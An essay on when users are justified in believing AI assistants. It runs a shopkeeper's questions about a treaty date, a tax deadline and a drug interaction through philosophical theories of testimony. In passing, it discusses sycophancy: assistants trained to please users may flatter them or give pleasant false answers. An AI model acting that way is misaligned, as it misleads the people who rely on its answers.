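# When users are justified in believing AI assistants without checking

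## What makes it reasonable to believe what one is told?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose computer system, built on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask assistants about history, money, health and much else, and usually believe the answers without checking them. Whether this is reasonable is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and the grounds of belief. Epistemologists have spent well over two centuries studying an older version of the question, which is when a person may believe something simply because somebody else said so.

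Suppose Ruth, who runs a small shop, asks an AI assistant three questions one evening. She asks what year two countries signed a certain treaty, for her son's homework, when a local business tax is due, and whether she can take a medicine from her doctor together with one from the supermarket. The assistant answers each question clearly, and Ruth believes all three answers without checking. But the questions differ a good deal. Many reference books give the year of the treaty, which will never change. One local office sets the tax deadline and may move it next year. The answer about the medicines may depend on the doses and on Ruth's health, and a mistake could make her ill.

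### True belief, justified belief and knowledge

If the assistant is right about the treaty, Ruth has a true belief, but a lucky guess could have given her one too. Whether her belief is justified depends on how good her grounds are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a justified belief has a strong connection to the truth, for instance through evidence or through a way of forming beliefs that tends to get things right. The connection need not be perfect. A passenger who reads the platform number off the station's board has a justified belief even on the one morning when the board is wrong.

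Knowing something takes more than being justified in believing it. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In one, a man has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The man's belief is true and justified, but hardly anyone would say that he knows it. Many philosophers now add a condition to exclude such luck, for example that the belief be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way.

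The main question for a user of AI assistants is when she is justified in believing an answer. Ruth cannot sort the true answers from the false ones before deciding which to believe, because if she could, she would not have needed to ask. She can only judge whether she has good grounds for believing an answer.

### Reductionism

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that epistemologists use "testimony" for any case in which one person tells another that something is so. A neighbour who mentions that the bakery is shut is giving testimony in this sense, just as a witness in court is. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI assistant's answers are testimony, but they debate the question using theories first developed for human speakers.

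The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates what those theories are about with two cases. In the first, a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you have no reason to doubt her. Your belief is clearly justified. In the second, a complete stranger tells you the same thing. You have no reason to doubt the stranger but also no particular reason to trust them, and it is much less clear whether your belief is justified.

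Reductionists think a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if two conditions hold. First, she must have positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Second, she must have no undefeated defeater, which is roughly an unanswered reason to think the testimony is false or probably false. The view is called reductionism because it reduces justification by testimony to other kinds of justification. The hearer perceives that somebody has said something, remembers how such reports have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true.

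The position goes back to David Hume's *Of Miracles*, published in 1748. Hume saw no necessary link between a report and the fact it describes. People trust witnesses and historians, he wrote, only because they are "accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality. He concluded that a kind of report deserves great confidence if it has always matched the facts, and less if it has sometimes failed to.

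Global reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. On this view, if a friend says that he has a new puppy, she may believe him because most people mostly say true things and she has her own grounds for thinking so.

Global reductionism requires reasons for trusting testimony that don't themselves depend on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits C. A. J. Coady with two objections. The first is that the search for such reasons runs in a circle or never ends. To confirm what Alice said, I may have to ask Bill. To find out whether Bill is trustworthy, I may have to ask Carly, and to vouch for Carly I need either Alice and Bill again or a fourth person. The second is that a fair test of testimony in general would cover history, medicine, biology and the rest, and nobody has the time or the means to confirm more than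 a small part of that in person. Ruth, for example, did not see the treaty signed. If she checks the year in a history book, she is relying on a historian, who relied on archivists and other historians. Taken strictly, global reductionism would leave people with almost no justified beliefs about anything they had not seen for themselves, which most philosophers take as a reason to reject it.

Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, also objects that it isn't sensible to measure the reliability of "testimony in general". People are very reliable about which music they like and rather less reliable about politics, and one overall figure would hide the difference.

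Local reductionists therefore require only that the hearer have reasons, not based on testimony, to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion about this sort of thing. Hearers can get such reasons. If a friend has told you about new pets before, and each time you visited and saw the animal, you have a small record of accurate reports that you checked yourself.

This version avoids the circularity, but it has difficulty with strangers. A traveller in a foreign city asks someone on the street where her hotel is, and the stranger says it is three blocks down the road. Most people think she may believe this. Yet she knows next to nothing about the stranger, and little about how honestly people in that city answer such questions, so it is hard to see how her reasons could fully justify her belief. Tim Kenyon, a local reductionist, replies that the setting supplies information even when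 the speaker is unknown. This reply has some force, since the traveller has presumably asked for directions elsewhere. But it is unclear how far that experience applies in a new city, and some of her beliefs about strangers will themselves have come from other people.

Critics raise two further problems. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without having any record of the parents' accuracy. Some research in social psychology also suggests that adults are poor at spotting false testimony, though other researchers dispute this. If the finding is right, a theory that makes justification depend on this skill implies that adults have much less justification than they suppose.

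### Non-reductionism

Non-reductionists think a hearer is entitled by default to believe what people tell her, without needing positive reasons. She keeps that right unless she has a reason for doubt (a "defeater") that her other evidence doesn't overcome. Some non-reductionists, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that she must also stay alert to defeaters in her surroundings.

The classic source is Thomas Reid, who answered Hume in 1764. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and have a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Even great liars, he thought, say many true things for every lie. He called the hearer's disposition the principle of credulity and described it as "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others" (quoted in Diller 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*).

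Reid's best evidence that people are naturally disposed to trust what they are told was that children start by believing everything and learn from experience to hold back. If trust came from reasoning and experience, as Hume held, it ought to be weakest in small children and grow as they learn more. Reid also argued that if hearers began evenly balanced between belief and disbelief, they would have to test each statement by reason before accepting it, and most people could not find reasons for even a thousandth of what they hear.

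The observation about children shows only how trust arises, and a reductionist can accept it and still ask whether the trust is justified. Non-reductionists answer with an analogy to the senses. Nobody has to prove that eyesight is reliable before believing that there is a chair in the room, and if perception can justify beliefs in this basic way, they argue, so can testimony. Reid himself thought the analogy imperfect, because a hearer relies on another person's authority and someone who simply looks does not. In his argument, the hearer's trust makes sense as a counterpart to the speaker's truthfulness, and he located both in human beings.

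### Defeaters

Non-reductionism relies heavily on defeaters, because they are its only limit on when a hearer is justified in believing what she is told. A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two main kinds, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defeaters gives an everyday example of each.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that there is a sheep there. The field's owner then tells her that there are no sheep in it.

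An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the basis of a belief is unreliable. Suppose a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line and believes that they are red. The superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. This gives the visitor no reason to think the widgets aren't red, since red widgets also look red under red light. But he can no longer judge their colour by how they look.

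A letter from the tax office giving Ruth a different deadline would rebut the assistant's answer. Learning that the assistant had relied on last year's rules would undercut the answer, although the deadline it gave might still be correct.

Defeat comes in degrees, so a defeater may only lower the confidence that is reasonable. A further consideration, called a "defeater-defeater", can also reverse the defeat. If the visitor carries a widget out into daylight and it still looks red, he may go back to his belief, even though the lamps are still there. Many philosophers also count doubts that a person ought to have, given the evidence available to her, which they call normative defeaters. If these didn't count, a hearer could protect any belief by refusing to think about it.

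Hume had already listed several grounds for suspicion that fit this scheme. When witnesses contradict one another, the hearer typically has reason to think that what one of them says is false. A witness who has a stake in what he claims, or who speaks hesitantly or too vehemently, gives the hearer reason to doubt him as a source but no evidence about the fact itself.

### The charge of gullibility

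The standard objection to non-reductionism is that it permits too much. Someone who reads an anonymous blogger's claim on an arbitrary website has no reason to doubt the blogger, since she knows nothing about him. The presumptive right seems to entitle her to believe the claim, and to reductionists this looks like gullibility.

Jennifer Lackey offers a purer case. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. It appears to be a diary in English. He reads on the first page that tigers have eaten some of the aliens, and he believes it. The diary is in fact genuine, reliable and in English. In *on testimony*, an interview with Marshall about her work, Lackey explains why she thinks Sam should still withhold belief. Deceiving others may be normal practice among these aliens. Their language may only look like English and use the sign for "not" to affirm things. What looks like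 a diary may be their science fiction. Sam cannot rule out any of this, so merely lacking reasons for doubt does not justify his belief.

Some non-reductionists answer that they do not share the intuition. Others look for a matching case in perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony describes one from Christopher Green, in which a person suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place and seems to see objects through a window. For all she knows, the window is a screen showing a magnified picture of somewhere far away. If she may believe her eyes without positive reasons, it is unclear why Sam may not believe the diary without them. One could also conclude that both of them need positive reasons.

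In *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, Perrine agrees that Sam does not know about the tigers, but explains this by a defeater. Sam is an ordinary adult who has learned many ways in which testimony can go wrong. He has also learned from experience that the stranger possibilities are very unlikely with human speakers. He has learned nothing of the kind about aliens, and he is aware that he has never dealt with one. So he ought to have doubts about the diary, and a doubt that he ought to have is a normative defeater. Perrine then changes the case so that Sam finds the diary on the path and never sees the alien. Sam now has no idea that the source is new to him, so a non-reductionist can say that he does know about the tigers.

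Lackey could object that this still amounts to demanding positive reasons. Perrine replies that lacking evidence about a source is not enough for a defeater. The hearer must also know a good deal about how testimony fails, which small children do not, so they keep their right to believe. That seems to save the theory, but it also means that Perrine's non-reductionist and a reductionist will often give the same advice to experienced adults who knowingly face a new kind of source.

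### When speaker and hearer both contribute

Lackey takes something from each side. She objects to reductionism because a hearer can have excellent reasons and still receive bad testimony. Palermos (2011) retells one of her cases in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*. Max has known Ethel for ten years and has every reason to think her reliable. Ethel is in the middle of a personal crisis that nobody knows about, and in her distress she tells him, without any evidence, that someone has stolen her purse. Someone has in fact stolen it. Max's reasons for trusting her are as good as ever, but Lackey concludes that he has not learned of the theft from her, because what Ethel said was true only by accident.

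Her own view, which she calls dualism, divides the work between the two parties. A hearer gets knowledge or justified belief from a speaker's testimony only if all of these hold:

1. The hearer believes the claim on the basis of what the speaker said.
2. The testimony is in fact reliable, or otherwise conducive to truth.
3. The hearer is a competent recipient, neither deaf to warning signs nor paranoid about them.
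4. The environment is suitable. (In a city where everyone else deceives outsiders, a visitor who happens to ask the one honest resident does not qualify.)
5. The hearer has no undefeated defeater.
6. The hearer has appropriate positive reasons for accepting the testimony.

Because justification now depends partly on the speaker's reliability, the reasons in the last condition can be much weaker than reductionists ask for. They only have to make it rational, "or at least, not irrational", to accept what the speaker says. Lackey thinks ordinary experience supplies plenty of them. Some concern the context, as when a listener is less critical at an astronomy lecture than at an astrology lecture. Others concern the kind of report, since people are usually right about what they had for dinner but less dependable about their children's achievements. Some concern the kind of speaker, since accountants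 tend to be reliable about taxes. A listener can have these reasons without having checked the individual speaker's record, so the traveller in the foreign city can still be justified.

Fricker has defended a different compromise, on which adults, but not young children, need positive reasons to believe what they are told. Critics reply that at least some of the hybrid views face the old objections or new ones, and the debate remains open. One might also object to Lackey's view that Max did everything anyone could ask of him, so it is unclear in what sense his belief is unjustified.

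The answer depends on a wider dispute between internalists and externalists about justification. Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is available from the believer's own perspective, such as her experiences and other beliefs. Externalists hold that it can also depend on facts she may be unable to detect, above all whether her belief was formed reliably. If two users have the same grounds for trust and receive the same answer, one from an accurate assistant and the other from an inaccurate one, an internalist will say that either both beliefs are justified or neither is, while an externalist may say that only the first user's belief is justified.

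Lackey's conditions draw on both ideas. They require Ruth to have some reason of her own to trust the assistant about tax deadlines, and the assistant to be reliable about them, whether or not she can tell that it is.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Ruth is relying on different things depending on whether the assistant searches the web. The assistant is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that its developers adjusted, using an enormous quantity of text, until it was good at predicting how a text continues. They then trained it further to favour answers that human raters or automatic tests score highly. Without web search, the model takes Ruth's question, calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate a long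 stretch of intermediate working in the same way. The system never looks up the treaty in a reference book. It produces the year from patterns that training left in the model's numerical settings, and the same process can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong year. Such an error is a kind of hallucination, a false statement that the assistant makes up and presents as fact. With web search, the system first sends queries to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the text that the model works from. The model then generates its answer in the same way, often with links to the pages. Searching helps most with facts like the tax deadline, which the local office may have changed after the training text was collected. It can also introduce errors, because the page may be out of date or about a different town, and the model may misreport a correct page.

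## Does the permission to believe people extend to AI?

Non-reductionists let a traveller believe a stranger's directions without any evidence about the stranger. If the same permission covers AI assistants, Ruth may believe all three of her answers until she has a reason to doubt one of them. If it doesn't, she needs some evidence that the assistant is reliable before she may believe any of them. Whether the permission extends to AI depends on why people have it. Philosophers have given several reasons, and some make sense only for speakers with minds.

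### Reid's two dispositions

Reid held that hearers tend to believe what they are told and that speakers have a matching tendency to tell the truth. Users clearly tend to believe AI assistants. A tendency to tell the truth is harder to find in the assistants, because Reid thought of truthfulness as a natural inclination to say what one really thinks, and an assistant may have no thoughts to report.

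Training might supply a substitute for a person's honesty. It pushes the system towards right answers when raters or automatic tests can identify them. But a rater who doesn't know the year of a treaty will tend to reward whichever answer sounds convincing. The system's tendency to answer correctly is therefore likely to be strong on some questions and weak on others, whereas an honest person is honest about most subjects.

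Another kind of view keeps Reid's pairing but makes no reference to the speaker's mind. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018) explains one from the philosopher Tyler Burge. People have competences for forming beliefs, such as perception and memory. On this view, a belief has a default warrant, or good standing, if it comes from the normal exercise of a competence that is reliable in normal conditions. The believer does not have to show that the competence is reliable. Graham counts understanding what others say as one such competence and accepting it as another.

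None of this requires the source to have a mind. The difficulty is with the phrase "normal conditions". Baggio explains in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* that Graham uses it for the circumstances in which evolution or learning selected the competence. Until recently, those circumstances contained only human speakers. Somebody who mistakes an assistant's message for a person's is using her ordinary competence in unusual conditions, like the factory visitor who has not heard about the red lamps, and her belief seems to keep its default warrant. Ruth, however, knows that a machine wrote her answers. Whether this knowledge defeats her warrant depends on what else she knows. It should not if she has good reason to think that machines answer such questions about as well as people do.

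### Burge's argument from intelligible words

Burge's argument for trusting speakers starts from the fact that a message makes sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* gives it in three steps: speech and writing indicate propositional thought (thought whose content can be true or false), propositional thought indicates a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge used these steps to support his Acceptance Principle, which holds that a hearer has a general right to accept what somebody presents as true, though counter-evidence can override this right. The hearer doesn't need to know the argument or be able to follow it, so a child who has never thought about rationality still has the right to believe her father about dinosaurs.

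Burge first held that this warrant could sometimes be purely a priori, meaning that it did not depend on sense experience. He later decided this was a mistake, because a hearer must perceive the words before she can understand them. This change did not affect the Acceptance Principle.

Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, identifies two default entitlements in the argument. The recipient may rely on her own understanding of the message and on the rationality of its source. Ruth understands her assistant, so only its rationality is in doubt.

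Before language models, a long, original and relevant answer nearly always came from someone who was thinking about the question. A person usually has to know something about a treaty to say anything sensible about it, so an answer's good sense was some evidence of its truth. With a language model, this evidence is weaker because the model can state the wrong year for the treaty as fluently as the right one.

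A follower of Burge might answer that a capable assistant is a rational source, since it can follow an argument, spot a contradiction and correct its own arithmetic. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that present systems lack genuine mental states, but points out that functionalist theories, which define mental states by what they do, leave room to grant them some. Even so, the last step of the argument would need support, because a rational source that aims at something other than truth, such as pleasing the person who asked, will sometimes say false things. With human speakers, Burge can ignore this possibility until there is evidence of it. But part of an assistant's training rewards answers that people like, and Bell lists sycophancy (roughly, flattering users and agreeing with them) among the traits that bear on whether to rely on language models. A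 user who knows this already has some evidence that an assistant may aim to please.

The rational source could also be the people who wrote the training text. Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, held that the hearer's entitlement "rests on a prima facie conceptual relation between assertions, reason, and truth", and the training text is full of assertions by reasoning people. This has some appeal for the treaty, since many of those people will have stated its year. But perhaps nobody has ever asserted that a person with Ruth's medical history, on her dose, can safely add that medicine from the supermarket. If the model composed the sentence itself, she may have no human assertion to rely on.

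### The assurance view

On the assurance view, a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her because the speaker guarantees its truth by telling her. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, explain that supporters of the view do not treat this guarantee as evidence. It is closer to a promise. It creates a relationship between the two people and entitles the hearer to complain if the speaker spoke carelessly.

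Álvarez and Espinosa also discuss Paul Faulkner's distinction between two kinds of trust. In predictive trust, a person depends on someone or something to do a thing and predicts that it will be done. In affective trust, she depends on another person and expects her dependence to give that person a reason to do it. A driver can trust her speedometer only predictively. If it fails, they say, it has not let her down, whereas a health professional who misses a common disease deserves blame. They conclude that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

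Part of their case comes from Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a machine could not be insincere. A person can believe one thing and say another without anything having gone wrong, but a machine that normally prints the result it has reached and one day prints something else has broken down. For Williams, asserting something involves deciding whether to say what one believes, so the machine's printouts are not assertions in the full sense.

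*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on an internet forum, makes a similar point about responsibility. People who assert things in public risk some of their reputation. Others remember who was right about what, ask them to explain themselves, and trace rumours back to whoever started them. The essay argues that AI text has nobody behind it who can be held responsible in these ways. It mainly criticises people who post such text as if they had written it, and its argument has less force against Ruth, who knows what she is using and can ask as many follow-up questions as she likes. The assistant even has a reputation of a sort, since people may stop using a product that misleads them. But the assurance view requires a speaker who has guaranteed this particular answer, and Ruth still doesn't have one.

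So the assurance view gives Ruth no default right to believe the assistant, and Burge's argument gives her one only if the answer comes, directly or indirectly, from a rational mind. Only the appeal to a reliable competence could support a default right to believe a source that has no mind and is accountable to nobody.

### What kind of thing is an assistant's answer?

Many philosophers ask whether an assistant's answers are testimony. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds three assumptions behind the usual verdict that they are not: a testifier must intend to tell somebody something, be open to criticism as a responsible agent, and be something people can trust and not merely rely on.

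Jennifer Lackey holds that only persons can testify, even though her definition of testimony seems to leave room for machines. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) quotes the definition, on which a speaker testifies that something is so if she reasonably intends her act of communication to convey it, or if others can reasonably take the act as conveying it. The second condition seems to let AI assistants in, since Ruth reasonably takes the assistant's answer as conveying a date. Lackey limits testimony to persons because they have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives" and other sources do not.

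Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" for a similar reason. They sound like someone making a statement when nobody is. She adds that a passenger who discovers this still has her basis for believing them. The railway company knows when its trains run and has set up the system to report it. So a belief can be reasonable even if it does not come from testimony.

Freiman denies that an assistant's answer is the joint testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training text. Those people never intended to tell the user anything, he argues, and calling the answer their testimony would obscure the responsibility of the engineers and companies that built the system. He also denies that the answer is the testimony of an expert community. When forecasters warn of a hurricane, the public relies on their judgement of what the computer models show, but a user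 of an assistant reads the output directly.

The case is sometimes different when an assistant searches the web. If it finds the tax office's notice and copies the date correctly, the tax office is telling Ruth when to pay, and the assistant is only relaying the date.

Freiman prefers to add a new category. He and Boaz Miller had earlier used the term "quasi-testimony". In 2023 he proposed "technology-based belief" for beliefs people form from a non-human source that produces ordinary sentences. A year later he added "AI-testimony", which requires that the output have propositional content, that no human be directly involved in generating and delivering it, and that the user experience it much as she would a person's words.

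These labels fit the case, but they don't help Ruth decide what to believe. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, complains that nobody has worked out when a technology-based belief is justified. Bell objects more broadly to inventing or revising concepts for AI. He would leave the word "testimony" alone and reason about assistants as if they were human testifiers, much as a scientist reasons with a model, while keeping track of where the likeness fails. Álvarez and Espinosa also reject "quasi-testimony", because they think testimony has value only as a practice among people subject to social norms.

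If assistants do not testify, perhaps they are instruments, like thermometers. Ernest Sosa, whose account both Freiman and Iizuka discuss, thinks that people may trust their senses without a reason but need a reason to trust an instrument. They can get one by using the instrument repeatedly with good results, or by hearing from others that it works. Freiman objects that such accounts suit dials and indicator lights. They explain how a driver forms a belief about her fuel from the position of a needle. But an assistant produces a complete statement, and an account of the user's belief must also deal with the content of that statement.

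Iizuka also discusses a difficulty that Freiman and Miller raised. No clock is perfectly accurate, so if people could learn only from perfectly accurate instruments, nobody would be justified in believing a clock. Iizuka replies that people don't believe the exact reading. Someone who sees 1:55:06 believes that it is about five to two. Even a clock that is always ten minutes fast can justify a belief about the time if its owner knows this and subtracts ten minutes. An instrument needs to be stable, which means that its readings have a constant relation to the world.

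People can use assistants in this way too. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing. A user who has noticed this habit can replace the word each time and still get a good translation. Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by how the user treats the output. A user who takes it at face value regards the assistant as a testifier, while one who corrects for its habits regards it as an instrument. Ruth takes all three answers at face value. She could hardly correct them, because an invented year isn't off by a fixed amount that she could learn to subtract.

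In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) starts from the view that a chatbot's sentences literally mean nothing. According to widely held theories, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something, follow conventions they could have broken, or stand in the right causal relations to the things they talk about. Mallory accepts that current chatbots do none of this, and suggests that users make believe they are talking to somebody. People can learn about the real world from this kind of make-believe. For example, someone who hears that Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is.

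Mallory applies this to ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by repeating users' remarks and asking how they felt. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum considered such reactions delusional. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

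Ruth may object that she isn't pretending. Mallory could reply that customers go along with automated ticket services in much the same way. But make-believe alone would not justify Ruth's beliefs, since people can play a similar game with a Ouija board and learn nothing from it. A pocket calculator is different because its workings reliably make its output follow the rules of arithmetic. Mallory thinks that whether an assistant's workings make its output match the facts depends on the particular system and the data behind it.

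Other philosophers think machines can testify in the full sense. Christopher Green argues that a belief from a machine can match one from a person in content, epistemic standing, the abilities the hearer uses and how the exchange feels to her, so no separate category is needed. Billy Wheeler, writing about robots in 2020, proposed instead that a machine can testify if it can deceive people or withhold information, depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that the ChatGPT of the time could do this. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) also defends AI testimony with an argument from deception, and concludes that "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary.

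If an assistant passed Wheeler's test, users would have little more reason to believe it. A machine that can deceive might mislead people deliberately, and not only by malfunctioning as a broken thermometer does. Wheeler also says that a machine's testimony justifies a belief only if the machine is reliable.

### Can people learn from a source that knows nothing?

Another argument seems to imply that Ruth cannot come to know anything from an assistant, whatever one calls its answers. It holds that testimony passes on knowledge, and that speakers cannot pass on knowledge they do not have. In Baggio's version, if a hearer knows something and believes it solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, then the speaker knows it too. Philosophers call this a counter-closure principle. On the usual view, knowing something involves believing it, so an assistant without beliefs knows nothing, and nobody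 can know anything solely on its word.

Lackey's well-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately from reliable sources. Her pupils believe her, and it seems plain that they learn something about evolution. Stella doesn't know it herself, because she doesn't believe it. Baggio adds a case from Federica Malfatti, in which a teacher called Lilith denies that humans are warming the climate but gives her class a careful seminar on how human activity warms it.

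The corresponding principle for reasoning also has counterexamples. A man with a 7 p.m. meeting looks at his expensive watch and reasons that, since it is exactly 2:58 p.m., he is not late. It is actually 2:57. He still knows that he is not late, even though he did not know his premise, because it was false.

Baggio's example for AI is an imaginary medical system called HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scan data and medical history. The system suggests that he might have stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors believe this output and go on to confirm the diagnosis. Baggio argues that hearers can learn from HealthBot-X, which has no beliefs, just as they learn from Stella and Lilith, who have the wrong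 ones, because all three convey accurate material by reliable methods.

A critic might object that Stella is only a conduit and that her pupils really learn from the textbook. Lackey replies that the textbook could still teach them even if a creationist had written it too. Another critic might deny that the pupils learn anything. In response, Baggio imagines a teacher who believes in evolution and gives the same lesson from the same sources. Most people would say that this teacher's class gained knowledge, and the two lessons have the same grounds.

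Baggio takes more seriously the objection that HealthBot-X does not testify, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it produces. The reply is that people can also judge performance without holding anyone responsible. They judge a heart by whether it pumps blood reliably, though a heart doesn't understand any rules. They could likewise judge an assistant by whether its output is accurate, meets its specifications and stays consistent in normal conditions. This is a sensible way to grade assistants, but it assumes that an assistant's function is to give true answers. If its function depends on what the developers selected for, and they selected partly for answers that people liked, then an assistant that gives a pleasant false answer may be working just as its training shaped it to.

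The medical case is also weaker than the classroom ones. The system suggested only that Tom *might* have the syndrome, and the doctors had to do further work to establish that he did. Baggio replies that the doctors gained a basic understanding of Tom's condition from the system before the test results came in. They may have, but the system had given them a promising suggestion, which is less than knowledge.

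If Stella's pupils know about evolution, the strict principle is false. One can learn from a source without beliefs if it is accurate enough, but Stella's case doesn't show that Ruth's assistant is. Stella's lessons are accurate because she understands her sources and sticks to them. An assistant's accuracy needs some other explanation, and Baggio simply stipulates that HealthBot-X is reliable.

Stella's case is consistent with a weaker principle, which Baggio mentions, that knowledge can pass along a chain of speakers who lack it as long as the first speaker had it. Biologists know about evolution, so Stella's pupils can know about it too. Likewise, the people who signed the treaty knew what year they signed it. But the answer about Ruth's medicines may not have started with anyone who knew it.

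AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, is a problem even for the weaker principle. Baggio cites it as a source of knowledge that biologists did not have before. But biologists checked its predictions against structures that laboratories had measured, which is how people come to trust an instrument.

### Calibration and default trust

Before relying on a thermometer, people expect someone to have calibrated it by comparing its readings with a standard and correcting or recording the error. They do not expect similar checks on their friends before believing them. Ruth needs a reason to think her assistant is accurate if assistants are instruments, but a non-reductionist may say she does not need one if they are speakers.

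Calling an assistant's answers testimony makes little difference for a reductionist. On Hume's view, Ruth should ask how often such answers have matched the facts. The label should not settle the matter for a non-reductionist either. If Green is right that an assistant's answers are testimony, supporters of the assurance view would have to accept that some testimony comes without any assurance, and their reason for trusting speakers would not apply to that testimony.

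The contrast between instruments and speakers is also less sharp than it looks. Few people calibrate their own thermometers, and on Sosa's account they may rely on what others tell them about the instrument. Conversely, under Perrine's non-reductionism, experienced adults should doubt a source they know is new to them, as Sam should doubt the alien's diary. The first users of AI assistants were in much the same position. Users have since gained experience, but experience of accurate answers is the kind of positive reason a reductionist requires.

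Non-reductionists can also appeal to the user's ability to notice errors. Iizuka reports a talk by Adam Carter, who was optimistic about getting knowledge from ChatGPT because users can filter what it produces, and works out what such a filter could achieve. Let *a* be the proportion of the assistant's statements that are true. Let *b* be the probability that the user judges a statement correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. She will then believe a true statement with probability *ab* and a false one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The proportion of her resulting beliefs that are true is

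*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If an assistant is right 60% of the time and a user correctly judges whether its answers are true 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers she believes are true. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, the figure is 60%, the same as if she believed every answer.

Iizuka does not claim that real users filter this well. Users learned to filter what human speakers say, and assistants may not give the same signs when they are wrong. Users who slip into treating the assistant as a person may also apply the wrong filter. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, likewise argues that chatbots pose a new problem for people's usual ways of judging sources. Ruth would notice if the assistant dated a nineteenth-century treaty to 1066, but she could not tell if it gave 1848 instead of 1847.

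### Can the developer vouch for the answers?

If an assistant cannot take responsibility for its answers, perhaps its developer can. Freiman notes that philosophers usually explain trust in a technology as trust in the people behind it. Someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Sanford Goldberg similarly observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program, not the computer.

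Bridges suit this explanation because their engineers know what load to plan for. The maker of a thermometer can state its range and margin of error, test it within that range and compensate a buyer if it fails. An assistant answers questions on almost any subject, so its developer can test it only on samples. Nobody there has considered Ruth's question, and the results for one version may not hold for the next. If the developer also warns users that the assistant can make mistakes and that they should check important answers, it has declined to guarantee any particular answer.

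In 2025, the digital-rights group EFF argued on free-speech grounds, in connection with the American lawsuit Garcia v. Character Technologies, that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users. A company can make such choices about an assistant's tone and opinions without vouching for every fact the assistant states, such as the date of a treaty, just as an editor can print a reader's letter without vouching for everything in it.

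Legal liability could help Ruth in another way. A company that must pay for the harm its wrong answers cause has a motive to prevent them, and a user who knows this has some reason to expect accuracy. Shoppers who know that the law punishes false weights have the same kind of reason to trust a grocer's scales. Most shoppers never think about that law, but an externalist could say they don't need to, as long as inspections actually keep the scales accurate.

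Testing and liability could therefore support something close to a default right, because a user could believe an answer without evidence of her own if others had already done the checking. But the right would cover only what they had checked. If a developer tested its assistant thoroughly on drug interactions and accepted liability for errors about them, that would support Ruth's belief about her medicines but not her belief about a local tax deadline.

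### Ruth's three answers

Ruth's belief about the year of the treaty is the easiest to justify. A local reductionist will accept it if, for example, the assistant has been right about the dates of events she remembers herself. If her default warrant rests on a reliable competence, nothing about this question obviously defeats it. Lackey's dualism requires Ruth to have a modest reason for her belief, which she probably does, and the assistant to actually be reliable. The assurance view gives her no default right, so she needs the kind of evidence that satisfies a reductionist. The same is true on Burge's argument if the assistant is not a rational source.

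DuVall (2026) takes a stricter view in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*. He accepts that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances, but argues that a belief formed merely on a model's word is unjustified under reductionism, non-reductionism and dualism alike. "Merely" is an important qualification, because an experienced user usually has more than the model's word to go on, including some knowledge of how such answers have turned out before.

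In the tax deadline case, it matters whether the assistant searched the web. If it copied the date from the local office's current notice, Ruth has a human source responsible for the information, and even the assurance view can let her believe the office. She still relies on the assistant to have found the right page and copied it correctly, and for that she needs the kind of reason she would need to trust an instrument. If she knows that the assistant did not search and that deadlines change, she has an undercutting defeater on any of the theories.

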